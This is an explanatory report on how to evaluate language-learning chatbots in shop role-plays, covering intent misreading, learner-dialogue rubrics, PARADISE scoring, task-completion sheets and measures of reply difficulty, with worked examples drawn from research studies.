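Suppose a learner at the counter wants another kettle of the same model and says, "You can give me other?" Chatbot A replies, "Course I can. There's a lovely glass one for thirty-five pounds." The chatbot has misunderstood the request, but its reply is fluent and on topic, so a teacher reading the transcript would probably pass it.

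Language models often guess when a user hasn't given them all the details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as coding and maths. The models averaged about 90% when they received the full instruction at once and 65% when a simulated user revealed it one piece at a time. They tended to fill in missing details themselves, answer too early and then rely on that answer.

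Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misreading more than forgetting. They split a chatbot's performance into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might have meant. The first factor is how likely the chatbot is to give a certain reply after settling on a meaning, and the second is how likely it is to settle on that meaning. Suppose a chatbot correctly takes "other" to mean the same model 40% of the time, and replies well in 95% of those cases. If the wrong reading never leads to a good reply, only 38% of its replies are good. Replying well after every correct reading would raise this only to 40%, so the developer should work on how the chatbot interprets the word.

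Liu and colleagues tested their explanation on four of the same kinds of task. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9% when it received the full instructions at once and 53.6% when it received them in pieces. Adding a memory store of facts from the conversation raised the lower score only to 56.5%, while having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9%. Rewriting also removes the back-and-forth, so the experiment doesn't fully separate misreading from difficulty with long conversations. Still, adding a memory feature may not do much to fix misreading, even if a vendor offers it in response to complaints. Liu and colleagues also observed that models often take a fragment as confirmation when the user meant it as a correction, and A2 learners speak largely in fragments.

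#### Recording what the learner meant

A transcript can't always show what the learner meant. The college's role card says that the kettle doesn't heat, but it leaves the learner to choose between a refund and a replacement. The evaluator should therefore play the recording back to the learner on the same day and ask, in the learner's first language if possible, "What did you want to say here?" A leading question such as "Did you want the same model?" may get a yes out of politeness. If the learner doesn't remember, the evaluator should record the meaning as unknown.

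Two teachers should each write down their guesses before they hear the answer. If time is short, they can ask only about the turns where their guesses differ, plus a few where they agree, because both may be confidently wrong.

The evaluator can then separate two kinds of failure. In a failure of interpretation, the reply fits something the learner didn't mean, as with the glass kettle. In a failure of reply, the chatbot interprets the learner correctly but still responds badly, as when B asked for a date that the learner had already given. The evaluator has to infer the chatbot's interpretation from its reply and, with a chain system, from the speech recogniser's transcript, so some cases will stay unclear.

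#### Giving credit for clarification

When the learner asks, "You can give me other?", chatbot B replies, "The same kettle, or a different one?" This question lets the learner get the right kettle, but a rater looking for smooth conversation might still prefer chatbot A, which made an offer immediately, because B added a turn without visible progress.

The rating scheme needs a rule that gives B credit for this without rewarding every question. A clarifying question counts as coherent if the learner's words could reasonably mean two things that call for different replies, as with "The same kettle, or a different one?" It counts as a failure if the conversation already contains the answer, as with "When did you buy it?"

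### A framework built for learners' conversations

Gao, Roever and Lau (2024), in *Interaction Matters*, offer the most detailed scheme for conversations in a second language. They built it to assess learners talking to each other, not chatbots. Raters give the whole conversation four scores from 1 to 5:

| Label | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic management | The speakers drop the topic | They extend it with clearly new content |
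| Tone | Very formal | Very informal |
| Opening | No greeting | A good greeting that suits the social situation |
| Closing | The conversation just stops | A detailed summary and a smooth ending |

Raters also mark 17 small features in the text. Seven concern words and grammar, such as reference words ("she", "it"), choice of tense, and switching into another language. The other ten concern whole utterances and include short listening signals such as "oh", feedback in the next turn, and finishing the other speaker's thought.

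The data came from 120 Chinese speakers, nearly all with good English. They worked in 60 pairs, and each pair held two English conversations of about half an hour. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's α) was 0.65 for the four labels and 0.63 to 0.64 for the features. α is interpreted like κ, so these values are moderate. The reported average of 1,760 turns per conversation can't be right, as it would mean about one turn every second. The researchers later cut all 120 conversations into 625 excerpts of up to 12 turns, which gives an average of at most about 62 turns per conversation.

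They then tested whether three simple statistical models could predict the four labels from the small features that people had marked. F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 to 0.77 for topic, 0.78 to 0.79 for tone, and about 0.95 or higher for openings and closings. BERT, an older language model that read the conversations without the marked features, did worse on all four labels, at 0.57 to 0.75.

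Gao and colleagues conclude that the small features explain the labels well. For openings and closings, however, the results may instead reflect how similar the excerpts were. One model had an accuracy of 0.975 and an F1 of 0.962 on openings. If 97.5% of the excerpts had the same score, a program could get these figures by ignoring the features and giving every excerpt that score. The openings were therefore probably too alike to test the features. Topic and tone are a better test, and the results there are respectable but not outstanding.

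#### The Chinese extension

*An Interpretable and Crosslingual Method for Evaluating Second-Language Dialogues* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the scheme to learners of Chinese. It used 10,908 short conversations, averaging six turns, and added an overall score from 1 to 5. Agreement was similar, with an α of 0.66 for the features, 0.67 for the four labels and 0.61 for the overall score. The features predicted the labels with F1 between 0.78 and 0.86.

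Reference words and feedback in the next turn were strong predictors in both languages. Fixed combinations of noun and verb stood out in Chinese, while tense and language switching mattered more in English. The tense result makes sense because Chinese verbs have no tenses. An evaluator who moves the scheme to Spanish or Arabic should therefore expect to keep the four labels but check again which features matter. The researchers also automated the scheme with software that marks the features, uses them to predict the four labels, and then predicts the overall score.

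#### Adapting it to a chatbot

The college could borrow the four labels after making some changes.

The rubric should score the chatbot and the learner separately, because a single score for the conversation could credit the chatbot for topics that the learner developed. The tone scale should measure whether the tone suits the situation. It currently gives its top score to a greeting like "Hey, how's going", which is fine between students but odd from a shop assistant. Topic management should also be judged by the situation, since a shop assistant who keeps introducing new subjects delays the customer's refund. A detailed closing summary would also be strange at a till.

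Small features such as a subordinate clause or a well-placed "might" show ability in a learner, but a language model produces them easily, so using them to judge a model requires new evidence. The scheme's speakers were also well above the college's A2 to B1 range. Most importantly, none of the four labels covers contradictions or misread intentions, so the college has to add labels for both.

### How well current models keep track

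Newer models still lose track when users change what they want. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models in conversations where a simulated user added details, revised them or switched to a related task. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems, but only from 86% to 80% on coding.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a situation learners will recognise, in which the user suggests a change and then drops it. They gave eight models 414 tasks in coding, maths, database queries and software tool use.

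| How the user gave the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions from the user | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user suggested and accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user suggested and dropped | 47.4% |

The dropped change did the most harm, although it left the task unchanged. In about 60% of the new errors that followed a dropped change, the answer included the detail the user had rejected. A learner who says "Maybe money. No, new kettle" could likewise get a refund instead of a kettle. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Stronger models exist, but a language app might well use one like Luna, because OpenAI suggests pairing its voice model with "a model like Luna" for high-volume work.

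For voice, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Audio MultiChallenge*. They recorded 47 people in 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight turns and scored each model's final reply. The best model had a pass rate of 54.65%. On items testing whether a model stayed consistent with its own earlier statements, the average pass rate fell from 33.3% when the user had spoken for up to a minute in total to 20.0% at three to five minutes. The number of turns made no clear difference, so the college should test with learners who talk at length, not just with more turns.

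Models did worst on items where speakers corrected themselves, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." They passed about 18% of these on average, which is worrying for a language-learning tool because learners often correct themselves.

These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the speakers were trying to make a model fail and each conversation ended once they had succeeded. Gosai and colleagues also gave every model the same error-free history, so the test can't show a model building on its own mistakes. Scores have risen since. The leaderboard for Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* lists pass rates with spoken output of 20.35% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime and 34.73% for its successor, version 1.5. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 48.45% for GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI says that its newer GPT-Live-1 keeps track better in long sessions, but it gives no figure.

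A score averaged over turns can hide how often whole conversations go wrong. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), models built and revised a software interface over five turns. The best model scored 74.9% per turn, but only 37.3% of its attempts passed all five. That is still higher than the 23.4% expected if failures were independent, so failures tended to cluster in the same attempts. The college should report both the share of coherent turns and the share of conversations with no failure.

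Most of these tests use simulated users and technical tasks, which are harder than returning a kettle. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses patients' real follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score still fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first question. The percentages from these studies won't carry over to chatbots A and B, but the college can test similar situations. It can ask some learners to mention a detail early that matters later, to suggest a refund and then drop the idea, and to correct themselves mid-sentence. These studies all tested single conversations, so the college also needs to bring learners back for a second session.

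### A coding sheet for six turns

In an invented six-turn exchange with chatbot A, the learner opens with "I buy this kettle Saturday and it not hot. I lost the ticket." A replies in turn 2, "Oh, don't worry, you won't need the receipt. Refund, or a new one?" The learner says, "Money... no, no. You can give me other?" In turn 4, A offers the glass kettle for thirty-five pounds. The learner answers, "No. Same, please." In turn 6, A says, "Same again, no problem. I just need your receipt."

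The evaluator fills in one column for each of A's turns. In the row for contradictions, the evaluator writes the number of the earlier turn that the current one contradicts, so that a second rater can check the claim quickly. This idea comes from *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which an AI judge lists the earlier lines that conflict with the current one.

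| Question | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the learner mean, according to the learner? | The kettle doesn't heat and the receipt is lost | "Give me another of the same model" | "I want the same model, not the glass one" |
| What meaning does the reply fit? | The same | A different model | The same |
| Does the reply fit the words of the last turn? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which earlier turn does it contradict? | None | None | Turn 2 |
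| Was clarification needed? | No | Yes, but A didn't ask | No |
| Type of failure | None | Interpretation | Reply |

A rater who checked each reply only against the wording of the previous turn would pass all three, but only turn 2 passes on the full sheet. A did handle the dropped refund correctly and understood that "ticket" meant the receipt.

The college can ask A's vendor to make the chatbot check what the learner wants before it offers a product. That might prevent the failure in turn 4, but not the one in turn 6, where A interpreted the request correctly but contradicted its promise about the receipt.

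For B, the college needs a second sheet that covers separate sessions. After each session, the evaluator lists what B corrected and what the learner said about their needs. When an item comes up in the next session, the evaluator marks it as kept, lost or contradicted.

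## Judging whether the task was completed

A conversation can be coherent throughout and still end with a refund that the learner never asked for. Whether this counts as success depends on what "task" means. For a company with a customer-service chatbot, the task is to get a result, such as a refund or a booked seat, and the conversation is the effort this takes. A language teacher sets a task to give the learner a reason to talk. Returning an imaginary kettle is a useful exercise because the learner can't finish it without describing a fault, answering questions and making a request in English.

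Chatbot A's habit of offering the refund early would therefore be good service, but it is bad teaching.

### PARADISE, the classic method for service dialogue

The best-known way of scoring service dialogue comes from AT&T's research laboratory in 1997. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, combined the success of a conversation and its costs in one number:

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

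- **κ** is task success. The evaluator writes a key of the facts that the two sides must exchange, checks how many came across correctly by the end, and corrects for chance as with two raters.
- **cᵢ** is a cost, meaning anything that the conversation should have as little of as possible. For example, c₁ could be the number of turns and c₂ the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. Σ adds up all the weighted costs.
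- **N** puts every measure on the same scale. It subtracts the average over all conversations and divides by the standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.
- **α** and **wᵢ** are weights, which set how much success and each cost count.

Users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a statistical method called regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings from κ and the costs. The evaluator can then use the weights to score further conversations without asking users again, although Walker and colleagues advise caution about applying them to other systems or tasks.

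Their own illustration, which uses made-up data, shows how much the weights matter. One train-timetable system checks each detail with a separate question, while another checks details as it moves on. The careful system has a κ of 0.78 and the quick one 0.56. But the sixteen imaginary users dislike repairs so much that the regression gives repairs a weight of 0.78 and success only 0.40. The quick system comes out ahead, at 0.44 against −0.44, although it gets more facts wrong. (The difference falls just short of statistical significance.)

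### What a cost per turn does to practice

Suppose the college tries PARADISE on 50 role-plays with chatbot A. It writes new role cards that vary four facts: what is wrong with the kettle, the day of purchase, the proof of purchase, and what the customer wants. Each fact has four possible values, which the cards use about equally often, so a random answer would be right 25% of the time. By the end of the role-plays, 170 of the 200 facts, or 85%, match the cards. All these figures are invented. They give:

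κ = (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.80

The college has to decide how to calculate chance agreement. In their main example, Walker and colleagues put the values of all the facts into a single table. Doing that here, with 16 values, would lower chance agreement to about 6% and raise κ to 0.84 for the same conversations. Walker and colleagues point out this inflation and suggest calculating κ for each fact and averaging the results, which gives the 0.80 above.

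Now suppose that chatbot B also reaches 0.80, but its role-plays average 14 turns and A's average 8. Over all 100 conversations, the average is 11 turns and the standard deviation is 4. N(κ) averages zero for both chatbots, so success doesn't affect the comparison. For turns, N is (8 − 11) / 4 = −0.75 for A and (14 − 11) / 4 = 0.75 for B. If the weight on turns is 0.4, A scores 0.30 and B scores −0.30. B scores lower because its role-plays average six more turns, about three of which are the learner's own. If the learner used those turns to explain the fault and ask for a refund, the formula penalizes B for giving the learner more practice.

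PARADISE derives its weights from users' satisfaction, so if learners enjoyed longer conversations, extra turns would raise the score instead of lowering it. But the score would then follow enjoyment, and in the spot-the-difference study neither the learners' floor share nor their uptake predicted satisfaction. The college could use the regression to predict how well learners later return an item to a person instead. However, sixty learners are only enough to estimate a few weights. Their levels also differ, and *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports experiments in which PARADISE could not distinguish between groups of users.

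A deeper problem is that κ doesn't measure who said what. The original table of facts for the train example has a column showing whether the user has to tell the system each fact or the other way round, but Walker and colleagues note that they don't use it for evaluation. A language teacher needs this column more than any other, although a train company can reasonably ignore it.

### What evaluators of task-oriented dialogue measure now

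Later research has not produced a standard replacement. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies, which measured 109 different constructs. Satisfaction was the most common, and 81 of the studies used surveys or ratings. Efficiency was among the four most common. Researchers often measured it in turns or minutes and often referred to PARADISE when defining it. Braggaar and colleagues conclude that efficiency depends on the task and context, since people who want to chat prefer longer conversations than people who want a quick answer.

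The review also found that few studies defined the construct they measured, and hardly any offered evidence that their measure was valid. Some used a single question about satisfaction to measure the whole construct. The systematic search ended in 2021, so the counts describe research from before ChatGPT, and the review covers language models separately. A college that receives a "92% task success" figure from a vendor should still ask what the learner had to do, who decided whether they had done it, and how much of the talking the chatbot did.

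### The same booking task with a chatbot and with classmates

Oeschger (2024), in *Chatbots in the English Classroom*, compared a chatbot with human partners on a task similar to the college's. The participants were 39 commercial apprentices in Switzerland, mostly at B1 or B2. In a written role-play, each had to find and book a hotel room for a company event. The room had to meet a list of requirements, such as space for 150 people and a price of no more than 1,500 francs. Oeschger randomly assigned 21 learners to a chatbot that two engineering students had built for the study, and 18 to a text chat with a classmate who played the hotel employee. The chatbot, which predated large language models, matched each message to one of a set of expected intentions and chose a reply.

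Oeschger counted the task as fully completed if the learner asked for all the required information, took it into account and booked a room. Learners who booked a room with most of the information counted as having partly completed it.

| | With the chatbot (21 learners) | With a classmate (18 learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 1 | 6 |
| Partly completed | 16 | 10 |
| Not completed | 4 | 2 |
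| Average time | 13.1 minutes | 16.8 minutes |
| Words written by the learner | 162 | 119 |
| Words per unit (roughly, a main clause and anything attached to it) | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Vocabulary diversity (higher means more varied) | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| Errors per unit | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The completion rates depend heavily on whether partial completion counts. Only 5% of learners fully completed the task with the chatbot, and only 33% did so with a classmate. Including partial completion raises the rates to 81% and 89%, which narrows the gap from 28 percentage points to 8.

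Learners wrote more to the chatbot than to a classmate, and in less time, but they used shorter units and less varied vocabulary. These differences were statistically significant. Their error rate was slightly lower with the chatbot, but not significantly. About 26% of their requests to the chatbot were inappropriate, for instance too abrupt or unclear, compared with about 19% of requests to a classmate, but this difference was not significant either. Learners completed more bookings with a classmate, so comparing the two partners by word count alone would give the opposite ranking.

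Oeschger attributes many of the failures to the chatbot's difficulty understanding learners. It could reliably handle only one request per message, so learners who sent their whole list at once had problems. A classmate could remember the list, compare it with the three rooms and suggest one. A current language model could do this too, so this study's completion rates are a poor guide to how chatbots on sale today would perform. But when the partner picks the room, the learner no longer has to ask about capacity, equipment and price, so a better chatbot could complete more bookings while giving learners less reason to write.

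### Misunderstandings as practice

PARADISE counts repairs against a system, but many researchers in language learning see them as a chance to learn, because a learner whose first attempt fails may have to find another way to say the same thing. They call this process negotiation of meaning. One speaker says something that causes a problem, the other signals it, the first responds, and the second may then show that the response has solved it.

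Yin and Satar (2020), in *English as a Foreign Language Learner Interactions with Chatbots*, looked for this process in typed conversations. Eight Chinese learners, four of them at a higher level, chatted for half an hour each with Tutor Mike, a chatbot for learners of English, and Mitsuku, a chatbot for general conversation. Both were older systems that did not use large language models. The researchers found 68 episodes, 26 with Tutor Mike and 42 with Mitsuku. (Their discussion presents these totals as rates per 1,000 words, but the rates in their results are between 2.1 and 3.8.)

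In 18 of the 68 episodes, learners reworded what they had said. In one, Mitsuku had described taking knowledge from the internet into its brain. The learner asked "how do you do?", apparently meaning how it did this, and Mitsuku answered that it was very well. The learner tried again with "how can you do it? take knowledge like brain?" The second question is still ungrammatical but much clearer, and the learner produced it because the first had failed.

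Other learners moved on. When Tutor Mike asked one of them "Which one of what?", she asked about a different book. In half of the 14 episodes between Tutor Mike and the higher-level learners, nobody responded to the signal. The learners had a list of topics but no task to complete, so they could drop any problem without consequences. Yin and Satar suggest that future studies use tasks.

Oeschger's results show that a task helps only up to a point. The hotel chatbot and its users signalled a problem 218 times in 21 conversations, compared with nine times in the 18 conversations between classmates. The other side responded by changing the topic 55 times and by expanding, shortening or otherwise rewording the message 82 times. The new version was more accurate 33 times, less accurate 26 times and about the same 23 times. Some learners cut their messages down to single keywords, which is a sensible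 way to deal with a weak chatbot but poor preparation for a conversation in a shop.

The college should therefore have someone read a repair before counting it as good or bad. A repair is useful practice if a learner changes "it not hot" to "the water stays cold" because a listener could reasonably have been confused, but not if she types "refund" three times because the software can't process her sentence.

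### When the chatbot does the learner's part

A fluent chatbot can also make the task too easy. *GELLI* (2026) describes a system that generates role-play scenes around practice goals, such as asking for a particular piece of information. Its evaluation measures whether the scene gave the learner a chance to practise the goal separately from whether the learner took it, while a completion rate combines the two. Across 232 scenes, learners had a chance to practise 760 of 841 goals and attempted 622 of those 760.

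That left 81 goals without an opportunity. In 53% of these cases, the character had pre-empted the learner, for example by volunteering information the learner was supposed to ask for. In 52%, the learner had no clear opening, and the two problems often occurred together. Pre-emption affected only about 5% of all goals, but the developers had designed this system around practice goals, and a chatbot without that design may well do worse.

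Chatbots also tend to take the initiative. In *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026), the chatbot's questions made up 31.4% of coded moves and learners' responses made up 27.2%. Learners rarely asked questions, but their questions were about twice as common in sessions with high learning gains (2.1% of moves) as in those with low gains (1.0%). More able or confident learners may both ask more and learn more, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking questions causes learning. It still gives evaluators a reason to record who started each exchange, particularly in tasks such as returning a kettle, where the customer has to start the conversation.

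### A scoring sheet for completion

The college needs a sheet that separates the result from the learner's contribution. For each fact on the role card, a rater notes whether the learner said it unprompted, said it after an open question, chose it from options, or only agreed when the chatbot suggested it. The rater also notes any help, judges the wording and records how the conversation ended.

In this invented example, the learner's card says that her kettle doesn't heat, that she bought it on Saturday and has the receipt, and that she wants a refund. She opens both conversations with "Hello. I buy this kettle Saturday." Chatbot A replies, "Not heating up, is it? And you've got the receipt?" She says "Yes, yes", A offers a refund to her payment card, and she says "Yes" again.

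Chatbot B asks what the problem is, and she answers, "It not hot." B asks whether she has the receipt, and she says, "Yes." When B asks what she would like, she is silent for four seconds, so it adds, "A refund or a new kettle?" She says, "Refund, please."

| What the rater records | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Refund, as on the card | Refund, as on the card |
| Day of purchase | Learner said it unprompted | Learner said it unprompted |
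| Fault | Learner only agreed | Learner said it after an open question |
| Receipt | Learner only agreed | Learner only agreed |
| What the customer wants | Learner only agreed | Learner chose from two options |
| Help | A supplied the fault and the refund without waiting | B offered two options after a silence |
| Wording | Too little to judge | Suits a shop |

By the end, all four facts match the card in both conversations, so κ is 1 for both. A finishes sooner and would get the higher PARADISE score if turns were penalized. The sheet shows that the learner did much more of the task with B.

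A fact and the phrase that expresses it may come from different speakers, so the sheet should also have a row for each phrase the college wants learners to practise. B said "refund" first, so the learner gets credit for making the choice but not for finding the word. Repeating the word may still help her learn it, so the rater should record the repetition and not mark it as a failure.

The college can adapt Oeschger's three-level scale for requests to score wording: inappropriate, partly appropriate and fully appropriate. Grammar needs its own score because "It not hot" contains an error but would cause no offence at a counter, whereas "You must give me my money" is correct but rather aggressive. In Oeschger's study, two coders agreed on completion in all eight transcripts they both checked, and reached a κ of 0.81 on the appropriateness of requests. The sample is small, but both judgements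 seem practical for two trained teachers.

The raters should also fill in the sheet for the role-plays the college recorded with people who have shop experience. If the assistants in those recordings nearly always ask about the receipt and the customers nearly always just say yes, neither chatbot should lose marks for doing the same. The college should not ask learners whether they succeeded instead of using the sheet. In Oeschger's study, about a third of the chatbot group thought they had completed the task, but only one of the 21 had fully completed it.

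#### Making the chatbot wait

Chatbot A named the fault before the learner mentioned it, so it either guessed or had the learner's role card in its instructions. To prevent this, the instructions for *AI Twin* (2026), a speaking-practice system, tell the chatbot never to state the learner's goals or rush through them, to ask one question at a time, to avoid yes/no questions, and to keep replies to two sentences. A separate set of instructions tracks whether the learner has completed the task.

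The college could ask A's vendor for a similar version that still allows yes/no questions, since shop assistants ask them all the time and learners have to be able to answer them. The vendor could also give the role card only to the part of the software that tracks completion, so that the chatbot really doesn't have the information. However, the chatbot would then be less able to steer the conversation towards a goal that the learner has forgotten, and *GELLI* shows that missing openings are about as common as pre-emption.

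Suppose the vendor supplies a version of A that waits, and the college runs 50 role-plays with it. The figures are again invented.

| | A as delivered | A told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Role-plays ending with the result on the card | 46 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Facts conveyed correctly | 170 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Correct facts to which the learner only agreed | 90 | 30 |
| Correct facts that the learner stated or chose | 80 | 120 |

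Every conventional measure of success is lower in the second version, but learners state or choose 60% of the facts themselves, up from 40%. This is closer to what the college wants learners to be able to do, because a person in a shop won't know what is on the role card.

The 11 unsuccessful role-plays still need attention, because adults who practise alone at home may give up after a few failures. The sheet shows where each role-play failed. A learner who explained the fault but couldn't ask for a refund probably needs a hint at that point, while one who never answered the first question may not have understood it.

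## Checking that learner and chatbot can understand each other

When a role-play ends unfinished after the shop assistant's first question, the learner may not have understood the question, or the chatbot's speech recogniser may have missed or changed her answer. These problems need different remedies, so the college has to test understanding in both directions.

### Estimating how hard a reply is

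The simplest method is to count the words in the chatbot's reply that a vocabulary list places above the learner's level. Such lists usually don't distinguish between a word's meanings, so if "pop" is listed at A2 as a kind of music, it also counts as A2 in "pop the refund back on your card".

Other measures describe a sentence's length, the depth of its grammatical structure, or the average distance between each word and the word it depends on. Long, nested sentences tend to be harder, but these measures don't capture the difficulty of a short one like "Card okay?". It has almost no grammatical structure, yet the learner still has to work out that the assistant is offering to refund her card.

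Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade at which a reader could follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"Shall I pop it back on your card?" has eight one-syllable words, which gives a grade of −0.7, below the first year of school. "Certainly. Refund or replacement?" has four words, nine syllables and two sentences, which gives 11.7, near the end of secondary school. Yet the second reply is probably easier for a learner whose role card mentions a refund and a replacement. One long word can largely determine the score of a short turn, whereas such distortions average out in a text of several hundred words.

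A CEFR classifier is a program trained on expert-labelled texts to assign CEFR levels. *Conversational Control with Ontologies* (2026) uses a simple kind, a decision tree with six features. Three of the six are readability formulas, so it is probably also unreliable on short replies. Neural classifiers work from the text itself, but their accuracy depends on their training texts. Most English collections with level labels contain long texts or isolated sentences, as *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026) points out, and lack the one-word replies and references to earlier turns that are common in conversation. *Ace-CEFR* (2025) provides short conversational passages, and classifiers trained on them rated difficulty more accurately than human experts did.

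Even a good classifier is imprecise. Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retcon*, used one with a mean squared error just under 0.4, counting each CEFR level as one unit. Its typical error is the square root of that, about 0.63 of a level. The college could use such a classifier to catch a C1 reply or to compare averages over many replies, but not to decide whether a single reply is A2 or B1.

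#### Dilaprix, an index for dialogue

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, combined 11 features into an index called Dilaprix. Four are readability formulas, five describe length and sentence structure, and two give the share of words on lists from elementary and middle-school English textbooks. The index is their average after scaling:

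Dilaprix = (1/11) × Σ τ(xᵢ), where τ(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − αᵢ) / (βᵢ − αᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of a feature in the reply, and αᵢ and βᵢ are its 5th and 95th percentiles in a collection of textbook dialogues. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Three features, including the share of simple words, are higher in easy text, so the index uses 1 − τ for them. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a short reply ending "Do you like meat?" scores 0.08, and an ornate one ending "do you have an affinity for meat?" scores 0.81.

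To validate the index, three experts each compared 100 utterances in all 4,950 possible pairs and chose the harder one. An utterance's difficulty was the share of comparisons in which the experts chose it. Dilaprix scores correlated with this measure at 0.950, slightly above the experts' average correlation with each other, 0.935. Pairwise comparison is sensible because people find it easier to rank two replies than to score one. However, no learners took part, so the difficulty ratings are the experts' judgements of what learners would find hard. A high correlation across the whole range also doesn't show that the index can separate neighbouring levels. The scale is relative to dialogues for pupils in grades 3 to 9, so the college can't translate a score of 0.3 into a CEFR level without its own comparison.

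Xu and colleagues also used the index to test prompting. They gave the language model Qwen-plus descriptions of the six CEFR levels, with examples. Its replies averaged nearly the same score at A1 (0.224) and A2 (0.231), then rose to 0.393 at B1. A vendor's "A1" and "A2" buttons may therefore produce similar language.

Models that Xu and colleagues trained on the 11 features covered a wider range, but they completed fewer of their dialogue tasks at the lowest setting. The best model succeeded in 87% of replies at that setting and in at least 95% at the higher ones. Some content needs a longer sentence, so the college may have to simplify the exercise as well as the chatbot's language.

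### Whether the level lasts

A chatbot that starts a conversation at the learner's level may not stay there. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) tested this with four small open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's prompt named a level (A1, B1 or C1), described it in words from the CEFR and asked for matching grammar and vocabulary. The researchers generated 30 nine-turn conversations for each model at each level, 360 in all.

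Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan scored the tutor's messages with three Spanish readability formulas, message length, the distance between grammatically linked words, and surprisal, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. Prompting the tutor to write at a given level had an effect. On one readability scale, which runs roughly from 0 to 100 with higher scores for easier text, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points below A1 messages, and C1 messages 12 to 17 below. But the levels overlapped widely, and the gaps shrank as the conversations went on. Messages generally became longer and harder to read at all three levels, which matters most for A1 learners. The researchers call this alignment drift.

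The student's prompt was the same at every level and did not specify one, so the tutor may have drifted towards the student's language. A real beginner's short answers might not have encouraged this. The readability formulas were also developed on longer texts. For both reasons, the size of the drift is uncertain.

#### Steering the choice of words

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, found drift with real learners too. They measured difficulty with the Token Miss Rate:

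Token Miss Rate = tokens above the learner's level / all tokens in the reply

A token here is roughly a word in its dictionary form. The researchers compared four ways of keeping a Japanese chatbot at the learner's level, all with the same model, Qwen2.5-72B:

- A simple prompt named the learner's level.
- A detailed prompt added a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the learner knew.
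- A re-ranking method generated five replies and used a word list to choose the easiest.
- A steering method called FUDGE intervened at every word. A small classifier estimated which level the sentence would reach with each of the 50 likeliest next words, and the system combined this with the language model's own preference.

FUDGE scores each word with a weighted sum, λa + (1 − λ)x, where a is the classifier's score and x is the language model's. The learners used a version with λ = 0.8, which put most of the weight on difficulty. In simulated conversations, fluency fell sharply when λ exceeded 0.9.

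Six university students, mostly at about A1 to A2, had a six-turn conversation with each version. After every reply they highlighted what they hadn't understood and said whether they had grasped the overall meaning.

| Method | Replies understood | Token Miss Rate, from learners' highlights | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
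| Re-ranking | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

Difficulty rose over the six turns with the prompts but not with FUDGE. The learners rated the easier versions as more natural, which supports comparing a chatbot with a person who is talking to a learner. But with six participants and at most 36 replies per method, one unusual learner could change the percentages a lot. The chatbot's words appeared on the screen while it spoke, so 83.3% may be too high for listening alone.

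Jin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between the Token Miss Rate and replies that learners didn't understand. They calculated that rate from the learners' own highlights, so the correlation mostly shows that learners who mark many unknown words also say they don't understand. It doesn't validate the automatic version, which uses word lists and counts any word missing from them as understood, so rare slang can lower the score.

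#### Tests from 2026

Kogan and colleagues used only prompting, but labelled every earlier turn of the conversation with its measured level so that each turn served as an example. Without sample conversations, the labels reduced the mean squared error against the requested level from 1.62 to 0.82 (a typical error of about 1.3 levels down to 0.9). With samples, the lowest mean squared error was 0.54. The same classifier assigned the labels and scored the replies, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier. The model was also an old version of Google's Gemini.

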